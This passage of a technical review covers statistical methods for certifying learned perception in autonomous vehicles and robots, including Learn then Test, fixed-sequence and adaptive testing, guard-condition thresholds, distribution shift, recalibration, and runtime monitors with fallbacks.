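Unlike conformal risk control, the method works even if more caution can increase the loss, as when early braking causes rear-end collisions. It can also handle several requirements at once, such as a limit on frontal collisions and another on unnecessary stops. Each candidate gets a p-value for every requirement, and the largest must be low enough to pass the test.

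Angelopoulos and colleagues used this method to set two thresholds for an image classifier. One determined when the system rejected an image as unfamiliar, and the other how many labels it included in its prediction set. The system could reject at most 5% of familiar images, and the prediction sets for the rest had to contain the true label at least 99% of the time. The chosen thresholds met both limits at the intended 90% confidence, and the system still rejected more than 99% of images from a different dataset.

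The formula for the p-value matters a great deal when failures are rare. The table uses exact binomial probabilities, which apply when each run either succeeds or fails. A common formula for any loss between 0 and 1 is

p = exp(−2n(α − R)²),

where R is the average loss in n runs and is below α. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives it as one option for choosing thresholds. For 1,000 runs without a failure and a limit of 1%, this formula gives a p-value of 0.82, compared with 0.00004 from the binomial calculation. An engineer who used it would reject a model with a perfect record.

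### What the experiments show

Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, compared Learn then Test with choosing the model with the lowest measured error. Each method chose from 12 versions of a clothing image classifier, and the required error rate was at most 20%. Over 100 random splits of the data, the version with the lowest measured error broke the requirement 53% of the time, compared with 3% for Learn then Test.

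Learn then Test's advantage in this experiment must come from the times when it approved none of the 12 versions, not from finding better models. A lower measured error always gives a lower p-value here, so if any version passes, the one with the lowest error does too. Farzaneh and Simeone then chose the approved version with the lowest error, so both methods choose the same version unless Learn then Test approves none.

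They repeated the comparison with 256 settings for software that divides radio capacity among phones. The setting with the lowest measured delay broke the 10 ms limit on average delay in 66% of runs, while Learn then Test had no violations. Most of this difference must also come from refusals, for the same reason. A safety test is often right to refuse to approve anything, but engineers are then left without a model to deploy.

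An average can also be the wrong quantity to limit. In the same radio system, one setting met the limit on average delay even though more than 10% of its delays were over 10 ms. Farzaneh and Simeone fixed this by calculating p-values for the 90th percentile of delay instead of the average.

### Getting by with fewer runs

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing the error allowance. Engineers rank the candidates before looking at the test data, starting with the one most likely to be safe. They test each in turn at the full 5% level and stop at the first that doesn't pass. An unsafe candidate can be approved only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

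Suppose engineers want the shortest braking distance that keeps crashes below 1% for the braking car's original module, which has no bias and a 2 m spread. They test 48, 47, 46, 45 and 44 m, in that order, on the same 299 recorded approaches. The first four distances are safe, with crash rates rising from 0.003% to 0.6%, and the last is unsafe at 2.3%. Testing in this order gives the engineers a 93% chance of approving 47 m, 67% for 46 m, 16% for 45 m and about 0.1% for 44 m. With a Bonferroni correction for five candidates, they could not approve any distance using 299 approaches, because each would need 459 without a crash.

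A bad order can waste the whole test, because one unsafe candidate at the start usually ends it. Engineers who are unsure of the order can start from several places in it and divide the 5% among them. They can also use a simulator to choose the order. The sequence still works if the simulator's failure rates are wrong but its ranking is good. Even a poor ranking doesn't increase the risk of approving an unsafe candidate.

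Adaptive Learn then Test saves runs by dropping weak candidates early. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) explains the idea with a roulette wheel: if a gambler can make money on average, the wheel isn't fair. Here, the gambler bets that a candidate is safe. Each candidate starts with a wealth of 1, and after every run the program multiplies its wealth by

1 + μ(α − L),

where L is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and μ is the size of the bet. If the candidate is unsafe, the bet loses money on average, so its wealth is unlikely to grow large. The chance that it ever reaches N/δ is at most δ/N. With 20 candidates and an allowance of 5%, a candidate passes when its wealth reaches 400.

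If μ is at its upper limit of 1/(1 − α), a single failure reduces the wealth to zero. With α = 0.01, a candidate then passes after 597 successes in a row, as with the Bonferroni correction. A smaller bet lets a candidate recover from a failure. With μ = 0.5, a failure roughly halves the wealth and about 137 further successes restore it, but a candidate with no failures needs 1,202 runs to pass.

Engineers can look at the results after every run and stop or continue as they like without increasing the error rate, which they can't do in an ordinary test.

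Farzaneh and Simeone tried this on 20 settings for the radio system. The adaptive method usually tested the unapproved setting with the most wealth, but sometimes picked one at random. After about 335 runs, it had found half as many reliable settings as random testing found in 2,000.

A looser version took only about 150 runs. It limits the average share of unsafe settings among those approved, instead of the chance of approving any unsafe setting. That may be acceptable for producing a long list of candidates, but it is poorly suited to choosing one safe model. If ten candidates pass and one is unsafe, an engineer who picks the fastest may pick the unsafe one.

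None of these experiments involves a vehicle, and an error limit of 20% is far looser than a safety specification.

### Choosing the most robust design

If several candidates pass, engineers can choose the one that best tolerates conditions outside the test. Deglurkar and colleagues proposed a measure of this. Let F be the whole system, and let p_ε(x) be the input x after a change of size ε, such as making an image brighter. The system tolerates the changes in the set

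S = {ε | E[C(F(p_ε(x)))] < c},

where C is the cost of the output and c is the limit on its average. The larger the set, the more robust the system. Deglurkar and colleagues report its size as a share of all the changes they considered.

The set for the runway-warning system was estimated by changing the brightness of its images. The table compares one tracker that doesn't use the detector's confidence scores with three that do.

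| Tracker | Tolerated changes, limit on missed objects | Tolerated changes, limit on false objects | Tolerated changes, limit on position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores confidence | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0% |
| Uses the latest score | 21.8% | 0% | 31.5% |
| Recent scores, linear model | 77.4% | 55.6% | 21.8% |
| Recent scores, lookup table | 82.3% | 16.9% | 18.5% |

Using uncertainty made the system less robust on missed and false objects. Deglurkar and colleagues suggest that even a tracker that uses uncertainty can do little to recover when brightness changes make the detector miss objects or report false ones. The lookup-table tracker had the lowest miss rate on unaltered images, 0.204 compared with 0.217 for the tracker that ignores confidence, but it tolerated fewer brightness changes.

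Some of the zeros are misleading. The tracker that uses only the latest score had the lowest false-object rate on unaltered images, 0.032, well below the limit of 0.11, so its set should include at least the case of no change. The set is empty because the method counts a change only if the average cost is below the limit with 90% confidence, and it had results for only 11 brightness levels. The position scores depend heavily on the chosen limit of 0.39, because the four trackers' costs on unaltered images ranged from 0.379 to 0.398.

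For the driving system, Deglurkar and colleagues altered the nearest vehicle's last recorded acceleration and steering, which the forecaster uses to predict its path. They paired two planners with two measures of uncertainty: the spread of the most likely path, and uncertainty about which of several paths the vehicle will take. The safety cost is how much closer the car comes to other road users than it would with a perfect forecast, so a negative cost means it stays further away.

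| Planner and uncertainty measure | Tolerated changes, good driving | Tolerated changes, safety | Safety cost without changes (limit 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 9.2% | 3.6% | 0.005 |
| Keeps its distance, spread of likeliest path | 0% | 3.6% | 0.004 |
| Keeps its distance, doubt between paths | 8.4% | 7.3% | −0.026 |
| Keeps to its lane, spread of likeliest path | 100% | 0% | 0.078 |
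| Keeps to its lane, doubt between paths | 100% | 0% | 0.083 |

An engineer who selected for robustly good driving would choose a lane-keeping planner, which broke the safety limit even without any changes. Its perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because a planner that ignored the other vehicle would be unaffected by any error in that vehicle's data.

The uncertainty measure matters as well as the planner. Judged on safety, the distance-keeping planner tolerated twice as many changes when it used uncertainty between paths as when it used the other measure, but its ordinary driving was worse. Testing the forecaster alone would not have revealed this trade-off.

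The size of the set treats every change as equally likely, its limit applies only to an average, and the tests don't run in a closed loop. The measure is therefore better for choosing among designs that have already passed a safety test than for testing safety.

### Setting a threshold for a risky maneuver

When a detection triggers a dangerous action, engineers can set a limit on the rate of false activations and then maximize the rate of correct ones within that limit. Fränzle and Hein (2024), in *Safer Than Perception*, applied this to guard conditions, the rules that must be satisfied before a vehicle makes a risky maneuver, such as swerving into the oncoming lane to avoid an obstacle.

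In their example, the car divides the road ahead into 15 cells and a classifier checks each one for a flat obstacle. Any obstacle large enough to matter covers exactly six cells. With perfect perception, the obvious rule of reacting when at least one cell contains an obstacle would give the same answer as a rule that requires any number up to six, because the true number of occupied cells is never between one and five.

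The rules give different results when perception is inaccurate. Suppose the classifier detects an obstacle in 85% of the cells that contain one and falsely detects one in 20% of the cells that don't.

| Cells required | False activation, no obstacle | Correct activation, one obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 83.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 95.4% |
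| 6 | 6.1% | 83.4% |

If engineers tolerate a false activation rate of 20%, they should require five cells. For a limit of 10%, they need six, and the car then reacts to fewer real obstacles. No rule in the table meets a limit of 5%. Requiring seven cells would reduce false activations further, but the car would then ignore a real obstacle even with perfect perception.

For more complicated rules, Fränzle and Hein list the combinations of cells that can't occur in reality. Perception can still report these combinations by mistake, so the program can be set to trigger the maneuver or not for each one. An integer program, which optimizes over whole-number choices, finds the settings that maximize correct activations within the limit on false ones. The list grows exponentially with the number of cells and becomes impractical well above 20, although grouping equivalent combinations makes it much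 shorter.

Which error to guard against depends on what the rule checks. Before swerving, the car must also confirm that the oncoming lane is empty. The dangerous mistake in this check is missing a car, so a few occupied cells should be enough to block the maneuver.

The figures assume that errors in different cells are independent, which Fränzle and Hein acknowledge is unrealistic for neighboring cells. If a reflection caused false detections in all 15 cells at once 20% of the time, the false activation rate would be 20% whichever rule the car used. Fränzle and Hein had not yet tested the method in experiments.

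Fixed-sequence testing could remove this assumption. Engineers would run the classifier on recorded scenes without obstacles and test the rules in order, starting with six cells and moving toward one. Every approved rule would meet the limit on false activations at the chosen confidence level, regardless of how the errors are related. The last rule approved would react to the largest number of real obstacles.

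### When no candidate passes

Learn then Test approves no model if the evidence is too weak, even if some of the candidates are safe. A model with one failure in 597 runs doesn't pass when it is one of 20 candidates, but its observed failure rate is only 0.17%, so a longer test might show that it meets a 1% limit. A model with 20 failures in as many runs needs to change, because more testing would probably confirm that it is unsafe.

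Suppose the specification allows crashes in fewer than 0.1% of approaches, and a fifth of approaches are in fog. If the braking car's module again has a spread of 1 m in clear weather and 3 m in fog, the car crashes in about 1% of approaches overall. Engineers have three main options:

- **Collect data and retrain.** Reducing the spread in fog to 1.9 m would be enough, but more foggy images can achieve this only if the uncertainty is epistemic.
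- **Narrow the operating conditions.** Almost all the crashes happen in fog, so keeping the car off the road in fog would nearly eliminate them. But if the car failed to recognize fog in one foggy approach out of ten, the crash rate would still be about 0.12%.
- **Change the controller.** Braking at an estimated 50 m would cut the crash rate to about 0.009%, but the car would stop 10 m from obstacles on average instead of 5 m.

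With these numbers, changing the controller is easiest, unless the specification also limits how early the car may stop. In other systems, engineers can use the test results to choose the right repair. If the integer program for a guard condition has no solution, no equivalent rule can meet the limit, so they have to improve perception or change the maneuver. Deglurkar and colleagues suggest collecting data where their robustness measure shows poor performance. Their forecaster did worse when they altered the other vehicle's steering in one direction than in the other, perhaps because its training data was biased.

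Each repair produces a new candidate, so the chance of approving an unsafe system by luck can grow over successive rounds of testing, just as it does when several models are tested together. If engineers allowed a 5% chance of approving an unsafe system in each round and kept producing unsafe systems, they would have a 40% chance of approving one within ten rounds, even with fresh test data each time. They can keep the total chance from exceeding 5% by allowing 2.5% in the first round and halving the allowance each round after that. With one candidate per round and a 1% limit on the failure rate, the first test takes 368 failure-free runs, the second 437 and the third 505.

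## When does evidence gathered before deployment stop applying?

A test result applies to one module with one controller, in the range of situations that the test sampled. If the braking car completes 2,995 approaches in Phoenix without a crash, engineers still know little about how it would perform in snow. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations used for training or testing and those met in operation. It can come from outside the system, as with snow, or from the system itself, because a new module or controller can take the vehicle into situations that the old one never reached.

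### Changes in the world

A safety guarantee based on earlier data may no longer hold after the environment shifts. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, road visibility and social norms as possible causes of such a shift. Replacing a camera can also invalidate the guarantee, even if the roads stay the same, because the module then receives different images.

The old evidence remains useful when a change only alters how often familiar situations occur. With a spread of 1 m in clear weather and 3 m in fog, the braking car crashes in about 1% of approaches if 20% are in fog. In a city where 40% are in fog, it would crash in about 1.9%. Engineers can calculate the new rate by counting foggy approaches, without labeling new images.

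However, the calculation assumes that fog affects the module the same way in both cities. If thicker fog raised the spread to 4 m, the overall crash rate would be 4.2%.

More generally, engineers can weight each old test case by how much more or less often its situation occurs in the new conditions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the difficulty of measuring these differences in frequency has held back the use of conformal prediction under distribution shift. Engineers can easily count foggy approaches, but they can't count how often each camera image occurs because almost every image is unique.

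### Changes that the system causes itself

Suppose a car's controller steers past parked vehicles so that the estimated gap is 1 m. Its perception module underestimates gaps by 0.5 m, so the car passes at about 1.5 m. Engineers retrain the module on recordings of these drives until the bias disappears and the error has a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The car would hit a parked vehicle only if the retrained module overestimated the gap by at least 1 m, or five standard deviations. Based on the recordings, the engineers would therefore expect a collision in fewer than one in a million passes.

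Without the bias, though, the car passes at about 1 m. From there the camera sees only part of each parked vehicle, a view missing from the recordings. If the spread is 0.5 m at this distance, an error of 1 m is only two standard deviations, and the car hits about 2.3% of the vehicles it passes. Retraining moved the car away from the positions where engineers had collected their evidence, even though nothing on the road had changed.

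This is closed-loop distribution shift. It can follow any change to the policy, which is the complete rule that turns observations into actions and includes the module and the controller.

One way to carry evidence across a policy change is to add a margin. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) uses the rule

r_new = q_old + M,

where q_old is the error threshold calibrated under the old policy, M is a bound on how much the change of policy could raise it, and r_new is the safety distance for the new policy. If q_old is 0.8 m and M is 0.3 m, the new policy has to keep 1.1 m away. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a similar offset. The guarantee is only as good as M, and a large M can make the system very cautious.

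### Calibrating for every position

Calibration can cause a closed-loop shift too. If engineers enlarge a detector's boxes to make a robot safer, the robot takes different routes and sees obstacles from new angles, so the data that justified the enlargement no longer match what the robot sees.

*Perceive With Confidence*, which adjusts a pre-trained obstacle detector, avoids this problem by calibrating on the worst error from any position:

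1. Collect a set of rooms in which the true positions of all obstacles are known.
2. Run the detector from every position that the robot might occupy in a room. Find the smallest distance q by which the boxes must grow on each side to cover all visible obstacles from all these positions.
3. Use conformal prediction to choose a threshold from the values of q, with one value per room.
4. In a new room, enlarge every box by this threshold on each side.

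Suppose the detector's boxes in one room are large enough from nine positions but must grow by 0.8 m to cover a chair from the tenth. The detector is right at 90% of positions without correction, but a new planner might send the robot straight to the tenth. The worst-case method gives the room a score of 0.8 m, so its guarantee doesn't depend on the route and applies to any planner that keeps the robot within the space known to be free.

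The researchers calibrated the method on 400 simulated rooms containing one to five chairs, with a target of 85% safety. The threshold was 0.75 m, compared with 0.05 m for a method that averaged over positions. They tested both methods in 100 new rooms with two versions of the planner, one of which put ten times as much weight as the other on the remaining distance to the goal. A miss means the robot treated part of an obstacle as free space at some point.

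| Calibration | Planner | Rooms with a miss | Rooms with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over positions | Original | 54% | 14% |
| Average over positions | More weight on the goal | 64% | 2% |
| Worst position | Original | 0% | 0% |
| Worst position | More weight on the goal | 2% | 0% |

The second planner visited positions that differed more from those used for calibration. With average calibration, this led to more misses but fewer collisions. A miss causes a collision only if the robot drives into the space it wrongly considers free. The results therefore support the claim that closed-loop shift makes perception less reliable, but not that it always makes the system less safe.

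In a laboratory, a four-legged robot using worst-case calibration avoided collisions in 27 of 30 chair arrangements. With average calibration, it had misses in every trial and collided in half of them. The 10% failure rate with worst-case calibration is below the 15% limit, but three failures in 30 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 24%, so the laboratory test alone can't confirm that the robot meets the limit.

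This protection makes the robot cautious. With the 0.73 m threshold used in the laboratory, the robot initially treats a 0.6 m wide chair as about 2.1 m wide, and a 1.8 m passage between chairs as about 0.4 m wide. It recovers some of this space as it moves, because it treats an area as occupied only if that area has been marked as occupied in every view so far.

Retraining the detector also helps, but it leaves less data for calibration. When the researchers used 200 rooms for retraining and 200 for calibration, the threshold was 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal in 94% of rooms. When they used 300 for retraining and 100 for calibration, the threshold rose to 0.93 m and the robot's success rate fell to 76%.

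The guarantee assumes that obstacles don't move and that new rooms come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms. It therefore covers a change of route but not an unfamiliar kind of furniture. In practice, "every position" means 2,000 sampled positions, and the planner has to use the same ones. The 85% applies to rooms, not visits, so a robot that works in a room outside that 85% could fail there every day.

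### When other road users react

Other drivers respond to a car's behavior, so a more cautious car can change the movements its forecaster has to predict. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, handled this by repeating the calibration. In each round, they ran the vehicle with its current safety distances, recorded how everyone moved, recalibrated, and shifted the distances most of the way toward the new values. They stopped when the distances barely changed.

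The process settles if each change to the safety distance causes a smaller change in the next one. Suppose running the car with distance q leads to a newly calibrated distance of 0.4 + 0.5q meters. If the car starts with a distance of zero and adopts each new value in full, the distance goes to 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75 m, and approaches 0.8 m. With 1.2q instead of 0.5q, the distance would keep growing.

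In simulations with three vehicles, all of which used calibrated forecasts, at most 10% of positions were supposed to fall outside the predicted regions.

| Method | Positions outside the region | Trials with a collision | Trials that reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated over four rounds | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Retrained and recalibrated over four rounds | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

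Recalibration alone came close to the target, but the regions started changing again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds. The percentages also appear to count individual predictions, so the share of trials with at least one error could be higher.

A shift can also make a system too cautious. In trials with two vehicles, up to 15% of positions were allowed to fall outside the calibrated regions, but only 0.3% did when the regions were calibrated just once. The car avoided every collision but sometimes got stuck. Repeated retraining and recalibration raised the share of successful trials from 90.5% to 97%, but 1.5% of trials then ended in a collision.

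### Checking whether an old guarantee fits new conditions

Engineers can also keep the original safety analysis and measure whether the module still behaves as the analysis assumed. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) does this with an interval Markov decision process, a model of the closed loop that gives each perception error a range of possible probabilities instead of a single value.

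The method divides the possible states into cells and counts how often the module makes each error in each cell. If 20 of 200 estimates in a cell have a certain error, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for its probability runs from about 6% to 15%. The method uses wider intervals because many of them must be correct at once. Software then searches the intervals for the probabilities that are worst for safety, which gives a lower bound on the chance that the system meets its specification.

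For new conditions, engineers collect true states paired with the module's estimates and calculate, for each cell, how likely the new error probabilities are to lie within the old intervals. The safety bound stays the same, but confidence that it applies can fall. Because the method needs the true states, engineers can use it to retest a system offline but not to monitor it on the road.

Peper and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent that moves toward a target whose position it can only estimate. The verified lower bound on success was 58%. In four sets of 1,000 runs under the original conditions, the agent always succeeded, and the median confidence across cells was between 65% and 78%. In ten environments with a large added bias in the estimates, success fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the median confidence was zero in all ten.

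The method detected severe shifts, but the experiment left out smaller ones because the researchers couldn't clearly classify them as inside or outside the original model. Gradual shifts are harder to detect and may be more common. The confidence test also did not include shifted conditions for the second test system, a simulated car that has to climb a hill.

The proof requires the intervals to hold in every cell, but the median confidence can remain high even if the module fails in 40% of the cells, and those cells might include the most dangerous states. Peper and colleagues chose the median because cells with little data made the lowest confidence unreliable. The median therefore works better as a sign of change than as the probability that the old guarantee holds.

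The safety bound also depends on how finely engineers divide the states into cells. In a separate test, reducing the cell width from 1 to 0.75 units raised the bound from 3.6% to 69.5% for the same system.

### What unlabeled data can reveal

A deployed system produces large amounts of unlabeled data. Engineers can use a classifier's confidence to estimate its accuracy on this data. Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of labeled test images. Engineers find the threshold that its confidence exceeds on 90% of those images, perhaps 0.7. If its confidence exceeds 0.7 on only 82% of new images, they estimate that accuracy has fallen to 82%.

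In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues improved this approach by setting separate thresholds or corrections for each predicted class and combining several measures of confidence. They tested it on everyday images with artificial corruptions and on images of skin lesions from other institutions. The average error in estimated accuracy was 3.1 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method.

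An estimate with an error of three points can reveal a large decline, but it is far too imprecise to check a failure limit of 0.1%. Estimates of sensitivity (recall) were off by an average of 15.8 points. For a pedestrian detector, sensitivity may matter more than accuracy, because a detector can be right about most objects and still miss many pedestrians. None of the experiments involved driving.

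Confidence can also stay high when a classifier fails. If a dirty lens makes it label everything "car" with complete confidence, an accuracy estimate based on confidence will be close to 100%. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) therefore also measures how varied the predictions are. One of its measures is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the table of predicted probabilities. The following values are for four images and two classes.

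| Predictions | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|
| Two confident predictions of each class | 2.83 |
| Four confident predictions of the same class | 2.00 |
| Four predictions of 50% for each class | 1.41 |

The measure is highest when predictions are both confident and varied, so it would also fall if the vehicle moved to a highway where almost every object really is a car.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Suppose the braking car judges distance only by how large the vehicle ahead looks, and it moves to a city where vehicles are 10% smaller. A vehicle at 45 m now looks like an ordinary one at 50 m. The images, estimates and confidence can be the same as before, but the car brakes too late. With the original 2 m spread, its crash rate would rise from 0.6% to about 39%.

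Collecting more unlabeled images would not help, because they show more precisely which inputs occur but can't reveal how the correct labels have changed (*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, 2026). To get a guarantee, engineers have to assume something about the shift. They might assume covariate shift, where the mix of images has changed but the right answer for each image has not, or label shift, where some types of object have become more common but each type still looks the same. The smaller vehicles violate the covariate shift assumption, because the same image now corresponds to a different distance.

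Li and colleagues designed their method for changes such as a new scanner, where the relationship between confidence and correctness stays roughly the same. For more severe shifts, they recommend labeling a small sample of the new data.

### When to retest

How much evidence engineers have to replace depends on what changed.

| Change | What can still apply | What engineers need to test again |
|---|---|---|
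| New module version | The proof that the requirement makes the system safe | The module's errors, its calibration and the closed loop |
| New controller | The module's measured errors in each state | The requirement, average error rates and the closed loop |
| New place or sensor | The proof about the controller, if its assumptions still hold | The module's errors and calibration, and the assumptions about the vehicle and road |
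| Drift alarm | Unclear until engineers know the cause | A labeled sample of recent data |

When engineers replace a module with a new version, they can still test it on old recordings that they didn't use for training or selection. But those recordings mostly show states that the system reached with the old module, so engineers also need to run the new one in closed loop. These runs can reveal new failures, like those that retraining introduced in TaxiNet, the runway network. The proof behind the requirement still applies only if it covers the kinds of error that the new module makes.

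A new controller can change a module's average error rate even if the module stays the same. Suppose a lane-keeping module violates its requirement in 0.1% of images near the center of the lane and 2% near the edge. If the old controller keeps the car near the center 99% of the time, the overall rate is about 0.12%. If the new controller keeps it there only 80% of the time, the rate rises to 0.48%. Engineers can calculate the new rate from the old measurements if they measured the two regions separately.

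This assumes that the distribution of errors in a given state stays the same. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) makes the same assumption but warns that a new policy can still change the errors within a region, for example if the car drives closer to the edge. The assumption is also doubtful for a forecaster, because other drivers may react to the new controller.

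The safest approach is to test the finished system again. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) retests a controller that switches between two policies, using new runs starting from states sampled from the deployment distribution. If k of N runs fail, the probability of safety follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution, whose 5th percentile equals the exact binomial lower bound on safety.

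**New place or sensor.** In a new city where the roads have the same grip and slope, the braking car's stopping distance is still 40 m, but the evidence about its module may no longer apply because vehicles, signs and weather can look different. Calibrating for every position doesn't solve this, since the calibration environments still have to represent the new ones.

A drift alarm triggered by a fall in estimated accuracy gives engineers a reason to investigate, but they need labels to measure how often the module now violates its requirement. If it does so in 5% of approaches, a random sample of 59 labeled approaches has a 95% chance of containing at least one violation. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% again would take 2,995 labeled approaches without a violation. An alarm based on images and confidence scores might also fail to go off in the city with smaller vehicles,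 so engineers should label some randomly chosen operating data even when there is no alarm.

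## What do runtime guarantees provide, and what do they depend on?

Runtime guarantees aim to keep a vehicle safe in conditions engineers have not yet tested, such as snow or an unfamiliar runway, without changing the learned module. The controller can leave room for errors up to a certain size, a monitor can switch to a fallback when the module becomes unreliable, or a program can correct the module's estimate before the controller uses it.

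### Leaving room for a bounded error

Suppose a robot must stay at least 5 m from a wall, and its controller sets its speed directly. Let h be the robot's margin, which is its distance from the wall minus 5 m. A control barrier function is a function like h that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety, and whose value the controller can keep from falling too fast. If the margin may shrink by at most half its current value per second, the robot's speed u toward the wall must satisfy

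u ≤ 0.5(s − 5),

where s is the true distance. The robot can approach at 10 m/s from 25 m away, but it has to slow down as it gets closer and never crosses the 5 m line.

The controller only has the estimate ŝ, which may be wrong. Dean and colleagues developed measurement-robust control barrier functions, which tighten the rule to allow for errors up to ε. For this robot, the rule becomes

u ≤ 0.5(ŝ − 5 − ε).

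With ε = 2 m, the robot stops at an estimated distance of 7 m, when the true distance is between 5 and 9 m. But if the module overestimates the distance by 3 m, the robot stops only 4 m from the wall, and the controller can't detect the error.

If ε is too large, there may be no action that satisfies the rule. Dean and colleagues therefore calculated how much error the system can tolerate in each state. It can tolerate more error where the controller's actions strongly affect safety, or where the system would stay safe without any action.

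This limit also shows where engineers need training data. Dean and colleagues assume that the module's error in a state is at most

Lγ + σ/√n,

where n is the number of training examples within a distance γ of that state, and L and σ are constants. To keep the error below a tolerable level ε̄, engineers need more than σ²/(ε̄ − Lγ)² examples nearby. If Lγ is 0.05 and σ is 1, a state that tolerates an error of 0.25 needs more than 25 examples, and one that tolerates 0.15 needs more than 100. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that this error model is simplified. Research on machine learning usually bounds the average error, not the error in every state.

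One test of the method used a simulated Segway and a module trained on 800 labeled camera images to estimate its position and tilt. From the same starting state, a standard controller left the safe set, while the robust controller, designed for errors of up to ε = 0.2, stayed inside it. The largest error in the robust controller's run was 0.201, so strictly speaking the proof did not cover it.

The method also assumes that each image contains enough information to determine the state, an assumption that fails when an obstacle is hidden. Engineers often let the controller relax the rule when no action satisfies it, and the safety guarantee no longer holds when it does.

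### Switching to a fallback

A fixed error bound can fail when the weather changes. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* shows this in 20 simulated runs of a taxiing aircraft with a perception network trained only on clear mornings. When rain started after 20 seconds, the network's estimates got much worse, and the aircraft left the runway in every run.

In this solution, the aircraft uses the network only while the network's errors stay within 1.3 m for position and 7 degrees for heading. If a monitor detects that the network has become unreliable, the aircraft brakes to a stop, which requires only its speed sensor.

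Stopping isn't always safe, so the controller has to plan the fallback in advance. In another of the paper's simulations, a drone crossing a busy road has to land if it loses its vision. The controller keeps a landing site on the near side within reach until it finds a path to one on the far side. A simpler controller, which looked for a landing path only after the vision system failed, crashed onto the road.

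The monitor gives each image an anomaly score, based on how badly a second network reconstructs the image after compressing it. Engineers then calibrate the alarm:

1. Run the system with ground truth available and find the first moment in each run when the error exceeds its bound.
2. Record the anomaly score at that moment.
3. Use conformal prediction to choose an alarm threshold that limits the share of such faults that the monitor misses.

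Only the first fault in each run matters, because the aircraft can still stop safely if the monitor catches that fault. Calibrating the monitor to a 5% limit on missed faults requires at least 20 runs with faults, and lower limits require more. With too few runs, the monitor can meet the limit only by raising the alarm every time.

The researchers calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others. The rate of missed faults stayed within the chosen limit at every setting, and the monitor raised almost no false alarms at limits as low as 5%. With a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs in which the monitor stopped the aircraft would otherwise have ended in failure.

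The paper's claim that certification takes orders of magnitude fewer samples than retraining is based on comparing 100 calibration runs with the 40,000 images used to train the original network. That comparison doesn't measure how many images the network would need to learn to handle rain. Each run also contains many images, and finding the first fault requires ground truth throughout the run. A retrained network might also let the aircraft taxi in the rain, while the monitor only stops it safely.

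The guarantee also depends on how well the calibration runs represent operating conditions. These runs included the rain, snow and darkness that appeared in the test, so the monitor had been calibrated on conditions that were new to the network. If operating conditions differ from those in the calibration runs, the limit on missed faults rises by an amount that engineers can't tightly bound without further assumptions.

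### A failure detector for the taxiing aircraft

Chakraborty and colleagues, who retrained TaxiNet on states from which the aircraft would leave the runway, also used such states to train a runtime failure detector. They trained it on 240,000 simulated images of three runways in the morning and at night, each labeled with whether the aircraft would leave the runway from that position. They tested it in evening conditions on those three runways and two others.

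Without calibration, the detector flags an image if it estimates at least a 50% probability of failure. Chakraborty and colleagues then used conformal prediction to choose a threshold that should give 99.5% recall, meaning that the detector flags 99.5% of failure images. This lowered the threshold to about 2%. They also tried recalibrating the detector with labeled images from the test conditions.

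| Threshold | Mean recall | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Calibrated offline | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| Recalibrated on test conditions | 99.5% | 87.3% |

Offline calibration missed its target because the test images differed from the calibration images. Recalibration fixed this, but it used simulator labels that a real aircraft would not have on an unfamiliar runway.

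Higher recall came with more false alarms. On a San Francisco runway in clear weather, the detector calibrated offline flagged 99.9% of failure images, but its accuracy was only 72.3%. Nearly all of its errors must have been false alarms.

The detector did poorly on failures caused by yellow lines on a test runway, because none of its training runways had such lines. It also made mistakes near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, where almost identical images can have different labels.

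In one version of the fallback, the aircraft slows by 0.01 m/s each time the detector flags an image. This reduced the share of states that lead to failure from 25.75% to 14.83%, a drop of 42%, compared with a drop of 20% from one round of retraining.

However, the comparison may overstate the fallback's benefit. At 25 images a second, an aircraft moving at 5 m/s needs 20 seconds of continuous alarms to stop. The calculation covers only ten seconds, so the fallback may have delayed some failures rather than prevented them.

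### Acting on the riskiest possible state

A perception contract lists the outputs allowed in each true state, but a car on the road doesn't know its true state. Miao and colleagues therefore use the contract's preimage, which lists the true states that could have produced a given output.

Suppose the braking car's module can underestimate distances by up to 3 m and overestimate them by up to 7 m. If it outputs 50 m, the obstacle could be anywhere from 43 to 53 m away. The correction gives the controller the riskiest distance, 43 m, which is below the car's 45 m braking threshold, so the car brakes immediately.

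This keeps the system safe if the set contains the true state and if any action that is safe in the set's riskiest state is also safe in its other states. In this example, braking for an obstacle meets the second condition, but steering may not. If the set includes positions near both edges of the lane, steering away from one edge could take the car over the other.

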